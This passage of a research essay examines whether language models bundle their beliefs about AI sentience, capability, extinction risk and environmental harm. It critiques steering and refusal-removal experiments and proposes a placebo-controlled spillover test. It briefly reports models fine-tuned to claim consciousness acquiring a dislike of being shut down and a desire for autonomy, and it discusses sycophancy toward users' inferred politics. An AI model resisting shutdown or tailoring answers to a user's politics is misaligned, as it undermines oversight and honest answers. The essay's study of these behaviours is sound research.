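Average belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 to 5.01 on a six-point scale, but this result is less reliable. Gemma-2-2B stayed at 5.00 in all three versions, and elsewhere the paper describes the question as having only four possible answers.

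Removing refusals did not significantly change the models' scores on two tests of reasoning about what other people know and want. Steering significantly lowered accuracy on one of the tests, by 6.8 percentage points from 40.5%, although the paper's abstract reports no impairment. The score on the other test fell by 4.3 points, which could be due to chance.

### Do the models reason from their own case?

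Some of these links are warranted. A model that became convinced of its own consciousness would have good reason to think other chatbots are conscious too, because they are the same kind of system and the evidence about them is nearly the same. It might also consider robots slightly more likely to be conscious. A conscious chatbot might make insect consciousness more plausible, but not under theories that tie consciousness to living tissue.

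Belief in God doesn't follow from claims about whether chatbots or animals have experiences. A believer and an atheist can agree completely about which of them do. It is even clearer that belief in vampires doesn't follow from these claims.

Steering raised the models' ratings of technology by 4.94 points, natural objects by 4.73 and chatbots by 4.54. If the models were reasoning from their own case, chatbots should have risen the most and natural objects, such as mountains, the least. Ordinary models rated technology 5.1 points lower than they rated humans, while steered models rated it only 0.3 points lower. Kim and colleagues suggest that the steered models have an "AI-centric bias", since they say chatbots and technology ended up furthest above the ratings people gave. But natural objects ended up 4.6 points above those ratings, compared with 4.4 for chatbots.

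Steering may instead have pushed the models towards answering about 7 to any question of this kind. Every rating question runs in the same direction, so this bias would look like a belief in minds everywhere. Gemma-2-9B's rating of humans fell from 7.72 to 6.84 under steering, which fits a pull towards one number better than a growing belief in minds.

Removing refusals from Gemma-2-9B gives another reason to doubt that a model's claims about itself drive the other changes. The model's rating of its own consciousness barely changed, from 0.00 to 0.15, but its ratings rose from 2.92 to 4.12 for animals and from 0.83 to 2.16 for chatbots, and its supernatural beliefs increased. It also described itself as more of an agent, so its view of itself changed somewhat, but a claim to be conscious can't explain the other changes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether such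 claims cause them.

### The control with physical attributes

The researchers also looked for effects of training inside Llama-3-8B by comparing the base model with its instruction-trained version. Instruction training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. In both versions, they found one direction that leads from complying with a harmful request to refusing it, and another that leads from denying minds in animals, machines and objects to affirming them. Two directions are unrelated if the angle between them is 90° and exact opposites if it is 180°.

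Instruction training widened the angle from 100° to 110°. It also widened the angle between the consciousness vector and refusal from 94° to 100°, but the angle between refusal and reasoning about other people's minds stayed at 86°. After training, affirming that something has a mind looked slightly more like complying with a harmful request. The effect is modest, since 110° is still much closer to 90° (unrelated) than to 180° (opposite).

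To test whether training had altered how the model represents any talk of robots or cheetahs, Kim and colleagues kept the subjects of the questions but replaced the mental attributes with physical or functional ones, asking for example whether the average robot has durability. With these questions, the angle with refusal did not change significantly, so the subjects alone do not explain the change seen with mental attributes.

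But training may have made the model less likely to endorse doubtful claims in general, which would also explain why its answers about vampires and astrology changed along with those about consciousness. The control doesn't rule this out, because robots plainly can be durable, whereas most of the claims about minds are doubtful, such as the claim that a mountain has free will. A control with false physical claims, such as that mountains can float, would help to separate the two explanations.

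The control also applied only to internal directions in one model, not to the answers of steered models. If a steered model also rated a mountain 7 out of 10 for speed, that would show that steering inflates ratings in general.

### What else the vector might carry

Researchers name a steering vector after the contrast they used to build it, but the vector can encode much more than that contrast. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector to make models reason like Kantians, who judge an act by the rule it follows, and another to make them reason like utilitarians, who judge it by the welfare it produces. Both vectors changed both kinds of reasoning by about the same amount. They mostly encoded a request to apply some ethical framework, and the part that distinguished the two frameworks made up only 5–8% of each vector's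 squared length. Xu and Sun recommend comparing any vector with one built in the same way for a competing target.

The consciousness vector has no such comparison. It contrasts affirmations with denials, which are a better baseline than neutral text, but the two sets of texts differ in more than their claims. The denials sound like an AI assistant ("As a large language model I am not sentient"), while the affirmations sound like a person describing an inner life. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the role-play even more explicit in a similar contrast, instructing the model to answer "as someone who believes they possess phenomenal consciousness".

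A change of character could explain most of the pattern. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three larger models play 275 roles and found that the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Steering Llama and Gemma models far away from the assistant made them write mystical, poetic prose. Steering two base models towards it made them mention spiritual or religious purposes much less often. Even without steering, conversations about AI self-awareness moved models away from the assistant.

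If the consciousness vector also moves a model away from its assistant character, the new character might both claim to be conscious and believe in ghosts, making the correlation between the two spurious. Researchers could test this by measuring the angle between the consciousness vector and the axis that Lu and colleagues found.

Side effects like these are common in steering and not specific to consciousness. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) found that steering models to reduce factual errors also shifted their political answers, with effects ranging from 25% rightward to 28% leftward depending on the model.

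### Is a more human answer a better one?

Kim and colleagues interpret the changes as a return of human beliefs that safety training had suppressed. They gave the models 95 questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Steering moved the models' answers closer to people's in all five areas. On the question of life after death, scored from −1 (a firm no) to +1 (a firm yes), ordinary models averaged −0.73, steered models +0.53 and people +0.61.

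The measure of closeness was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is the share of people who choose an answer and *q* is the probability that the model gives it, then, adding over all the possible answers,

divergence = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

A lower figure means a closer match. Steering reduced the divergence by 0.83 on average, and removing refusals reduced it by 0.31.

This measure penalizes confident disagreement heavily. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question. A model that answers yes 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.19, while one that answers yes half the time has a divergence of 0.19. A model can therefore seem much more human just by becoming less sure. This could account for some of the average improvement, but not all of it, because on life after death the steered models moved well past neutral to the human side.

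On the questions about minds, steering made the models' answers much less like people's. Across the four categories that people also rated, ordinary models were 0.6 points from the human average. Removing refusals increased the distance to 1.6 points, and steering to 3.8. Ordinary models matched people closely on chatbots, technology and natural objects.

Animals are the exception, and the complaint about safety training has some merit in their case. Ordinary models rated animals' minds 2.2 points lower than people did, and there is good evidence that many animals have minds. A model that underrates them might give bad advice about their welfare. But steering the models is a poor remedy, because it pushed their ratings of animals 1.3 points above people's and raised their ratings of televisions even more.

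Matching the public is also the wrong goal for many of these questions. The survey includes questions about whether the respondent had a bar or bat mitzvah as a child and keeps a religious object at home. A model can get closer to the human answers only by claiming experiences it hasn't had. On God, ordinary models were almost exactly neutral, which seems reasonable for an assistant with users of every faith and none. Kim and colleagues worry that suppressing spiritual belief could stop models from engaging properly with religious users. That would be a real loss, but a model can explain a religion well without professing it, and the survey didn't test the quality of the models' explanations.

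### Honesty, or another change of state

Evidence from a larger model suggests something different. The commercial models that Berg and colleagues tested mostly reported no experience when asked without preparation. The researchers also told the models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into the process. After this prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported subjective experience in 66% of attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, and the other five models in every attempt. When the models wrote about Roman history instead, only Claude 4 Opus ever reported experience.

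They then steered Llama 3.3 70B using features, which are patterns of activity that a separate program had picked out and labelled. They chose features whose labels mentioned deception or role-play. After the self-focused prompt, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of attempts when they turned these features down and in 16% when they turned them up. If the model were only playing a part, one might expect it to claim consciousness more often with these features turned up.

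The same features affected factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. It was more truthful with them turned down in 28 of the 29 comparable categories. Berg and colleagues infer that the features may control honesty in general, and that the model may be performing when it denies having experience rather than when it claims to have it.

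The inference is weak for two reasons. First, the experiment compared turning the features down with turning them up, so it doesn't show that turning them down made the model more truthful than usual. Turning them up may only have made it less truthful. Second, changing the features had no effect on claims of experience without the self-focused prompt. If turning them down made the model honest about an experience it really had, it should also have reported that experience after writing about Rome.

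The labels may also be wrong. In DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla's *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features automatically labeled "deception" rarely activated when models lied strategically, and steering more than 100 such features did not stop the lying. These results are preliminary, but they make it risky to assume that a feature's label describes what it does.

Kaiser and Enderby tried a similar self-focused prompt on open models. Qwen3-32b's average probability of answering yes to questions about its own sentience rose from 0.05 to 0.31, mostly because of a few questions, such as whether it can attend to its own mental states. But its probability of saying that humans are sentient fell from 0.96 to 0.68, and Llama3.1-70b's fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Qwen also became less likely to agree that it was *not* sentient. Discovering that it was conscious would give a model no reason to doubt that humans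 are, so the prompt seems to have muddled the models' answers more than it made them accurate.

Taken at face value, the two steering experiments had opposite results. In the small models, consciousness claims came with belief in werewolves, while in Llama 3.3 70B they came with fewer popular misconceptions. The models and methods differ, so both results could be right. But the results suggest that a model's other answers depend on how researchers produce the claim, not on anything that follows from being conscious.

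### The questions left out

Neither experiment included questions about extinction, what AI systems can do, or how much energy and water they use. Kim and colleagues came closest to an environmental question when they asked whether the environment experiences emotions. We therefore don't know whether a model that claims to be conscious would also raise its estimate of the risk to human survival, though VanRullen's argument gives little reason to expect it.

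Kaiser and Enderby cite work by Chua and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models to claim that they are conscious. They found that the models developed preferences absent from the training examples, including a dislike of being shut down and a greater desire for autonomy. A model could acquire such preferences, and become more dangerous as a result, without changing its estimate of the probability of extinction.

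## Testing a model by changing one answer at a time

When steering a model changes both its answers about vampires and its claims about consciousness, researchers can't tell whether one change caused the other or the steering caused both. In a cleaner experiment, researchers change only what the model reads. They show it a passage about one of the four questions, check that its answer to that question changes, and measure its answers to the other three.

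In a comparison of many models, those that give low probabilities of AI sentience might also give high estimates of AI's electricity use because of their release dates or their companies' policies. In an experiment, the same model answers with and without the passage, so neither factor can explain a difference between the two sets of answers. Researchers also learn how far the first answer moved, which they need to work out how far the others should have moved. The method can also detect a package that every model shares.

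People's opinions on different topics can be correlated even when changing one barely affects the others. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, gave Americans one of four newspaper opinion pieces, or none. The pieces argued against government spending or interference in transport, tax, veterans' health care and banking. Opinions on different topics correlated at 0.22 on average among political professionals, journalists and other elites, and at 0.06 in an online sample of the public. But reading a piece moved the elites' opinions by 0.22 standard deviations on its own topic and 0.01 on the others. For the online sample, the figures were 0.42 and 0.004. If opinions about AI behave similarly, a change in a model's answer on sentience after a passage about water would mean the topics are more tightly linked in the model than in people, even if the correlations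 were the same.

The passage must bear on only one question. Otherwise, as Coppock and Green point out, if two answers change, the passage may have affected both directly. News of a huge data centre built to train a more powerful model is evidence about both electricity use and capability, so a passage about inefficient cooling would be better.

### One context, many copies

To change a model's answer about environmental harm, researchers write a short conversation in which the user shares a passage about data centres. They then make several hundred copies of the conversation and ask one of the four questions in each. This way, the model can't adjust its answer about sentience to fit its answer about environmental harm. The same test isn't possible with people, because they remember their earlier answers.

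A second set of copies starts with a placebo, a passage of similar length, source and tone that has no bearing on the question. The effect of the real passage is the average answer after it minus the average answer after the placebo. Without the placebo, researchers could mistake the effect of reading any gloomy report about industry for the effect of learning about data centres.

The questions need balanced wording here too, because a passage might just make a model say "yes" more often. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) describes a set of questions in which "yes" is no more likely than "no" to be the liberal answer.

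### Four ways to move an answer

| Method | Example | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | A report that data centres use more electricity than analysts thought | A similar report about cement works |
| The user's opinion | "I think AI uses an appalling amount of water." | The same opinion held by a neighbour, or a similar complaint about golf courses |
| A cue to the user's politics | "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." | "As a keen gardener, I want your view on the following question." |
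| Fine-tuning | 200 accurate but worried answers about data centres | Balanced answers to the same 200 questions |

Published estimates of AI's energy and water use differ so much that researchers can show a high one to some copies of a model and a low one to others without inventing evidence.

An opinion can also be evidence, because the person who holds it may know something. To account for this, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compared a model's probability when the prompt contained no opinion, a third person's opinion and the user's own opinion. They measured changes in log odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] for a probability *p*. The user's opinion moved GPT-4o-mini by 0.40, but a third person's opinion had already moved it by 0.32, so pleasing the user did not explain most of the change. The user's opinion moved Llama 3.2 3B by 0.55, while a third person's moved it by −0.08.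 Atwell and colleagues note that quoting only one outside opinion may hint at the user's own, so the comparison could underestimate deference.

Cues to a user's politics can greatly change a model's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 politically divisive survey questions to six models. Without a cue, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. It changed by at most five percentage points when the user claimed to be a university researcher studying AI.

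The models may already assume that a researcher is asking, which would make describing the asker as a researcher a poor placebo. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. A prompt with no cue is therefore not neutral, and describing the asker as a gardener is a better test of whether any personal detail changes the answers.

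A test needs both stated opinions and political cues, because a model that responds strongly to one may ignore the other. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested both on 13 models, scoring answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Kimi-K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing user profiles, but moved slightly away from opinions that users stated. Llama-3.3-70B's answers differed by 4.6 points between profiles and 10.3 between stated opinions. Models that were more influenced by profiles tended to be less influenced by stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76).

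Fine-tuning can shift a model whatever the examples contain, so the placebo is another fine-tuned model. In the economics experiments by Graham and colleagues, Claude wrote the left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to each question in a single reply, so that they would differ only in slant. Comparing a model trained on either set of slanted answers with one trained on the balanced answers separates the effect of the slant from the effect of training.

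### What a complaint about water can reveal

Suppose a user complains about AI's water use, and the model's estimate of the probability that some AI system is sentient falls from 8% to 5%. Water use has almost no bearing on sentience, so even fully accepting the complaint would not justify the lower estimate.

The model may have inferred that people who complain about water usually dismiss machine consciousness (stereotyping), then moved towards the view it expected this user to hold (deference). Fu and colleagues similarly use "stereotyping" to mean inferring a person's stance from an identity label alone. A simpler explanation is that the model is responding to the angry tone, which is probably the case if the complaint about golf courses lowers the answer on sentience just as much.

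In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran the closest known test of this in current systems. Scripted users revealed their views on abortion to six AI systems, then asked whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok 4.3's answers followed the user's unstated politics, differing by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between strongly conservative and strongly liberal users.

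The other five results are not all reassuring, because Claude Opus 4.8 took a clear position on guns in only 99 of about 750 answers and Gemma 4 in none, which left little or nothing to measure. The users had also just asked each system to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal. That request may have made their politics more salient and increased Grok's spillover.

### The spillover table

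Researchers can put the results for all four questions in a four-by-four table. Each row is the topic of a passage, and each column is a question they asked afterwards. Reading along a row shows what Graham and colleagues call breadth. For each cell outside the diagonal,

excess = (answer after the passage − answer after the placebo) − warranted change

In the earlier invented example, news of rapid progress raised the probability of very capable AI by 2030 from 0.3 to 0.7, so the risk to human survival should have risen from 0.064 to 0.096. Suppose the model's answer for that risk is 0.064 after the placebo and 0.15 after the news. The increase is 0.086, which exceeds the justified increase of 0.032 by 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

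The other cells in the table below contain invented numbers, in percentage points. The sentience passage favours theories on which computers can be conscious, and the survival passage describes a safety technique that has failed. Each cell outside the diagonal shows the observed change, the warranted change, and the excess, which is the first minus the second.

| Topic of the passage | Sentience | Capability | Human survival | Environmental harm |
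|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | moved by +4 | 1 − 0 = +1 | 3 − 0 = +3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Capability | 5 − 4 = +1 | moved by +40 | 8.6 − 3.2 = +5.4 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Human survival | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 | 1 − 0 = +1 | moved by +6 | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 |
| Environmental harm | −3.4 − 0.6 = −4 | −4 − 6 = −10 | −2.5 − 0.5 = −3 | moved by +40 |

The bottom row is the clearest sign of a package. Evidence that AI uses a lot of electricity should slightly raise the other three answers, because it suggests that computing is expanding quickly. All three fell instead, as they would if the model had learned the combination of views that the professional critics hold.

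The 5.4-point excess after the news about capability is weaker evidence, even though it is larger than two of the three excesses in the bottom row. The model's answer rose by 8.6 points. In the earlier example, the same news justified a rise of 0.4 points for a sceptic and 16 for a pessimist, so the model may be more pessimistic than the invented forecaster. The extra three points of risk after the passage on sentience are harder to justify. Even if conscious AI were ten points more dangerous, a four-point rise in the probability of sentience should add only 0.4 points to the risk.

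The passage about electricity lowered the estimate of the risk to survival, but the passage about the risk barely changed the answer on electricity. A correlation between the two answers would not have shown this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

Percentage points can also understate changes to small probabilities. The falls of 3.4 points for sentience and 4 points for capability look similar. But if sentience started at 8% and capability at 30%, the falls in log odds are 0.59 and 0.20, so the answer on sentience moved about three times as far on that scale. Researchers should report changes on both scales.

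### Asking together and asking apart

People often ask a chatbot several questions in one conversation, so researchers should also have the model answer all four questions together, in random order.

If the passage about electricity lowers the answer on sentience only when the model has already answered the other questions, the passage alone isn't enough to create the link. The model may be keeping its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, or the list of questions may lead it to answer like a familiar kind of AI critic. If the answer falls by the same amount when each question is asked in a separate conversation, the passage is enough by itself. The link could also appear only in separate conversations, perhaps because the model treats the topics as unrelated when the questions appear together.

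Another version of the test could tell the model about the supposed connection between the topics. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* did something similar with 2,414 people, who read facts about inequality and social mobility with or without explicit cues about related issues.

### Two tests to borrow from

Researchers who edit facts stored in a model already test both what should change and what shouldn't. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of changing the US president from Biden to Trump. The First Lady should change too, but the country's capital, currency and language should not. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes similar tests from the RippleEdits benchmark. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model's answer about his sibling's occupation should change,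 but its answer about who his mother is should stay the same.

Scores on the two kinds of test can differ widely. *SUIT* (2025) reports RippleEdits results for 100 edits. Two editing methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, scored 100% on preservation but only 21% and 26% on logical generalisation, which tests whether facts that follow from the edit also change. A third method, MEMIT, scored 7% on preservation and 19% on logical generalisation. On preservation alone, AlphaEdit and SUIT would have looked perfect. A test for packages that checked only for unwanted changes would have the same flaw, because a model that ignored all evidence would pass.

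Even with plain facts, researchers have to decide which other answers should change when one does. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse, so giving Alice a new father should also give her a new mother. This rule is false for many real families. How much one answer about AI should affect another is far more open to dispute, so researchers need to set an acceptable range in advance.

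The other useful method checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models related questions separately and checked the answers against ten rules. One rule is that the probability of an event must equal the weighted average of its probabilities with and without another event. They scored each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model, and set the threshold for failure at 0.01, roughly the score for giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the weighted-average rule in 45–47% of cases.

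A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass several of these checks. Paleka and colleagues also found that making a model more consistent on one rule didn't reliably make it more consistent on others. For the same reason, a good result in one row of the spillover table doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

Atwell and colleagues apply this idea to changes in probability. They ask a model how likely a claim *X* is, how likely some evidence *E* would be if *X* were true, and how likely *E* would be if *X* were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should reach after seeing the evidence:

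*P*(*X* given *E*) = *P*(*E* given *X*) × *P*(*X*) / [*P*(*E* given *X*) × *P*(*X*) + *P*(*E* given not *X*) × *P*(not *X*)]

Even with no opinion in the prompt, the typical gap between this figure and the model's actual answer was 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Those gaps are several times the excess of 0.054 in the invented example. Larger models may do better, but the stated probabilities of models like these are too unreliable to show whether a small excess is real. This problem does not arise in cells where nearly everyone agrees that the warranted change is close to zero.

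A model can also reach the right probability for the wrong reason. Atwell and colleagues found that when models had responded too weakly to evidence, deferring to the user usually brought them closer to the correct probability. Comparing the answer with the placebo would reveal the deference even when the final probability looked right.

### Setting a pass mark

A model that answers at random and a model that never changes its answers would both show little spillover on average. To pass, a model should meet four conditions when it reads relevant evidence:

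1. Each passage moves the answer to its own question in the right direction, by at least an amount fixed in advance.
2. The passage also moves the answer to a closely related question. For example, evidence of higher electricity use should raise the model's estimate of data centres' emissions.
3. In every other cell, the 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the warranted range, widened by two percentage points at each end.
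4. The model refuses fewer than 10% of the questions in each cell, and its refusal rate differs by no more than five points between the passage and the placebo.

A model that never updates fails the first two conditions. So does a model with a scripted answer about sentience, whose zeros in the sentience column would otherwise look like good reasoning. The third condition is stricter than finding no significant difference, a result that a small or noisy study could easily produce. With 150 copies for the passage and 150 for the placebo, random answers between 0 and 100 would give a confidence interval about 11 points wide, which could not fit inside a four-point band around zero.

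Refusals need their own condition because scoring them as 50% can hide spillover or create the appearance of it. When Timoneda scored refusals at the middle of the scale, the measured effect of the user's views on DeepSeek's answers about abortion fell from 1.53 points per step to 0.36. On climate change, the effect for Gemma rose from 0.20 to 0.69 because almost all of its refusals were to climate sceptics.

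The same limits on unwanted changes and refusals apply to opinions and political cues, where almost no change is warranted outside the topic the user mentioned. The first two conditions don't apply, because a model can reasonably ignore a bare opinion. But a model that doesn't change its answers should pass only if it has also passed the test with evidence.

The reliability figures from Kauk imply that one model's repeated estimates of extinction risk have a standard deviation of about four percentage points. If the other answers are about as noisy, then with 150 copies per condition, each measured change would have a confidence interval of about ±0.8 points. A model with no excess anywhere would pass the third condition in all twelve cells about 90% of the time. The full table would take 4 × 4 × 2 × 150 = 4,800 conversations, or 9,600 if the researchers also used evidence that should lower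 each answer.

Those copies should use many different passages, because 150 answers to one passage could all reflect a quirk in its wording. If the effects vary a lot between passages, the study will need more passages, and a small pilot can show how many. The analysis must also account for answers that resemble one another. When Timoneda grouped answers from the same conversation, the *p*-value for Grok's spillover rose from 0.001 to 0.022.

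Researchers should register the passages, placebos, warranted ranges and pass mark before collecting any answers. Otherwise they could widen a range after seeing that a favoured model had missed it. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt registered in advance which attitudes should change, and by how much, in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each, reported in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*.

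The registration should also name the exact version of the model, because a pass for one release is weak evidence about the next. Timoneda compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. The newer version no longer moved its answers on abortion towards liberal users, but it still moved them towards conservative ones. The average answer barely changed, though, from 5.10 to 4.72 with refusals scored at the midpoint.

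## Should models be trained to keep independent claims independent?

If the spillover test shows that a complaint about water changes a model's answer about consciousness, the developer has to decide whether to correct this through training. The argument for doing so has four premises.

The first is that the four questions depend largely on different evidence, with capability and human survival as the main exception.

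The second premise is that if a group tends to hold two views together, that is no evidence that one supports the other. Philosophers dispute this, and much of their dispute also applies to AI.

The third is that a package does more damage in a model than in a person. Suppose 1,000 people estimate the probability that some AI system is conscious, and their errors are independent and typically 10 percentage points. Most of the errors cancel, so the average is typically off by only about 0.3 points (10/√1000). If all 1,000 people get their estimate from one model that is 10 points off, the average is also 10 points off. Real people copy one another, so the real difference is smaller. But ChatGPT alone answers billions of prompts a day, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude notes that all copies of a model share the same weights, so their mistakes compound.

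The last premise is that models treat the four questions as a package and that developers can train them out of it without doing more harm than good. Nobody has shown this, so developers should measure spillover between the questions before they train against it.

### Can one side be right about everything?

In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), Joshi defends the second premise by asking what would have to be true for one political side to be right on every issue. He cites a survey in which 406 online participants rated nine claims on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes, policing and the minimum wage. A single dimension explained 44% of the variation, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the nine answers were unrelated. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that the police unfairly target African Americans, which is about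 as strong as the correlation between height and weight among male students.

If one side is right about all nine claims, the other is wrong about all nine, and ignorance can't explain that. Laypeople who took a hard physics test with two options per question would get about half the answers right, and their mistakes would be too scattered to form a second cluster opposite the physicists. One basic error can cause many others, but only on questions that depend on it. For example, an engineer planning a moon landing with the wrong figure for lunar gravity would get the calculations that use that figure wrong. Joshi thinks it more plausible that neither side is right about everything and that partisans get their views from influences unrelated to the truth. People in either cluster should therefore be less confident in their views.

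This argument is weaker for AI than for American politics. Joshi says the pressure to moderate grows with the number of unrelated issues, but there are only four issues here, and two are closely linked. People who argue about AI also form more than two camps. Many critics doubt both that AI is very capable and that it threatens humanity, many safety researchers believe both, and some enthusiasts believe only that it is very capable. If the safety researchers are right, the enthusiasts are still right about capability, and a single mistake about capability could explain both of the critics' errors.

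In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén replies to Joshi that it can be rational to distrust the other side even on an unrelated topic. If you think someone is wrong about climate change, you should conclude that they reasoned badly or had misleading evidence. Either makes it somewhat more likely that they are also wrong about whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, especially if they get their information on both from the same place. Bad sources alone can explain why a group is wrong about many things. You can also trust your own side without thinking it is always right, just as it makes sense to believe a weather forecast every day if the forecaster is right on 90% of days.

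Others defend partisan trust in similar ways. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) explains this trust as an inference that people on one's own side are more likely to be right. Sinhababu's *In defense of partisanship* argues that one party's media may be more reliable than even nonpartisan media if the social causes of bias are concentrated in the other party's coalition.

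These arguments concern whom to believe when you can't check a claim yourself, so they do little to justify a model treating separate questions about AI as one package. If a user gives a badly wrong figure for AI's water use, the model has some reason to give that user's other claims less weight, but not to change an answer about consciousness that it based on other sources. Dellsén also accepts that this kind of distrust can be rational for each person but bad for the community, and suggests that remedies should focus on institutions such as the media. A chatbot that answers billions of prompts is more like a news organisation than like one of its readers, so his argument gives some support to training models to keep independent claims independent.

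Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, goes further and argues that finding yourself in a cluster should make you *more* confident that you are right about everything. Imagine a large population answering *n* unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some people think independently and have a probability *p*, greater than one half, of getting each answer right. The rest copy all their answers from an opinion leader. For an independent thinker, the probability of any particular set of answers with *m* right is

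*p*<sup>*m*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *m*</sup>

If independent thinkers have a probability *p* = 0.6 of answering each of four questions correctly, they have a 13% chance of getting all four right and an 8.6% chance of giving any particular set of answers with exactly one mistake. The correct set is therefore the most common one among them, so they form a cluster around the truth. Followers form clusters around their leaders. With ten questions, a random independent thinker has a 0.6% chance of being right about everything, but if there are two clusters and you are at the centre of one, your chance is about 50%.

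Hedden's result is compatible with decoupling for two reasons. First, he says your confidence should be about 50% on any single question where the two clusters disagree, unless you have further evidence. You can therefore become more confident in the whole set while becoming less confident in each disputed answer. Second, the independent thinkers in his model answer each question separately. If they are all equally competent, you can't use one of their answers to predict whether the next is right, so they form a cluster without any correlation between their answers. The correlation comes only from the followers, who copy whole sets of answers.

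A language model's answers could likewise match those of AI critics on all four questions because each answer was based on the evidence for that question. Hedden's argument would justify that agreement, but not the answers of a model whose answer about sentience fell after a complaint about water. Hedden suggests that people use introspection to find out whether they have followed a leader, and researchers can use the spillover test to check a model.

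### Worldviews, balance and who decides

The answers may go together because they come from a coherent worldview. Econlib describes two such theories about politics. Thomas Sowell traces the clusters to a "constrained" and an "unconstrained" vision, and George Lakoff traces them to unconscious beliefs about family structure. Joshi replies that a principle rarely settles a factual question. Two people who both prioritize helping the worst off can disagree about the minimum wage because they disagree about whether it destroys jobs. And if it takes five separate principles to explain nine opinions, we still have to ask why one side would be wrong about all five.

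Distrust of technology companies is the most plausible worldview of this kind for AI. Someone who has caught AI companies exaggerating could reasonably doubt what they say about both energy use and capability, because much of the evidence on both comes from the companies. This link is real, and a test should allow for it. But it only justifies giving less weight to the companies' own figures, not doubting a grid operator's meter readings or a program the user watched an AI system write.

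Shared opponents can also produce something that looks like a worldview. Sinhababu argues that coalitions come first and party ideologies develop around them. For example, labour unions and environmentalists have different concerns but unite against businesses whose pursuit of profit conflicts with both. Artists, workers and environmentalists could unite against AI companies in the same way. Each of their complaints might be true, but the alliance doesn't make any of the complaints more likely to be true.

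Another worry is that training would remove real links between claims along with false ones. That would happen if developers rewarded models for keeping every topic separate, so the target for each pair of questions has to be the warranted range of association rather than zero.

Someone has to set those ranges, and AI companies are not neutral judges. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it doesn't train its models to decide which instructions are good for society, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Deciding which claims about AI bear on one another would give it similar power over questions of fact. OpenAI also has a stake in the answers, since all four questions affect its reputation and one goal in its *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A developer could, for example, train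 a model to treat the developer's own safety failures as irrelevant to the risk from future systems.

Developers could limit this power by training only on pairs of claims that experts from rival camps agree are almost unrelated, and by publishing the experts' ranges. Some cases would still be hard to classify. Hedden calls two beliefs unrelated if they are independent given the evidence that bears directly on them, leaving out evidence about who believes what. But he also cites an argument he made with Kevin Dorst that these two kinds of evidence can't be cleanly separated.

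Developers might also misunderstand decoupling as a demand for mixed opinions, which would create false balance. A decoupled model can agree with one camp about everything if the evidence supports it. Mixed opinions aren't necessarily rational, either. Joshi imagines a man called Bill who forms his political views by reading tea leaves and ends up with four conservative opinions and five liberal ones. Bill fits neither cluster, but his views are not rational. A quota of mixed opinions would also make a model's answers depend on each other, which is the problem decoupling is supposed to solve. A model that had agreed with the critics on three questions would have to disagree on the fourth.

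Researchers who use models to simulate the public need the opposite, because a simulated population without human correlations between opinions would be useless to them. Developers could meet both needs by training the assistant to keep claims independent only when it answers in its own voice, and by judging its personas against survey data. Both kinds of answer come from the same network, though, so training one could change the other. Simulated partisans already follow their party more closely than real ones do, so slightly weakening the correlations between their opinions might even help.

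### Neutral, calibrated and decoupled

People often confuse decoupling with two other goals. A model is *politically neutral* if it treats political sides alike, for example by explaining each side's case equally well. It is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often claims turn out to be true, so that about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely are true. A model can have either property without the other, and neither guarantees decoupling.

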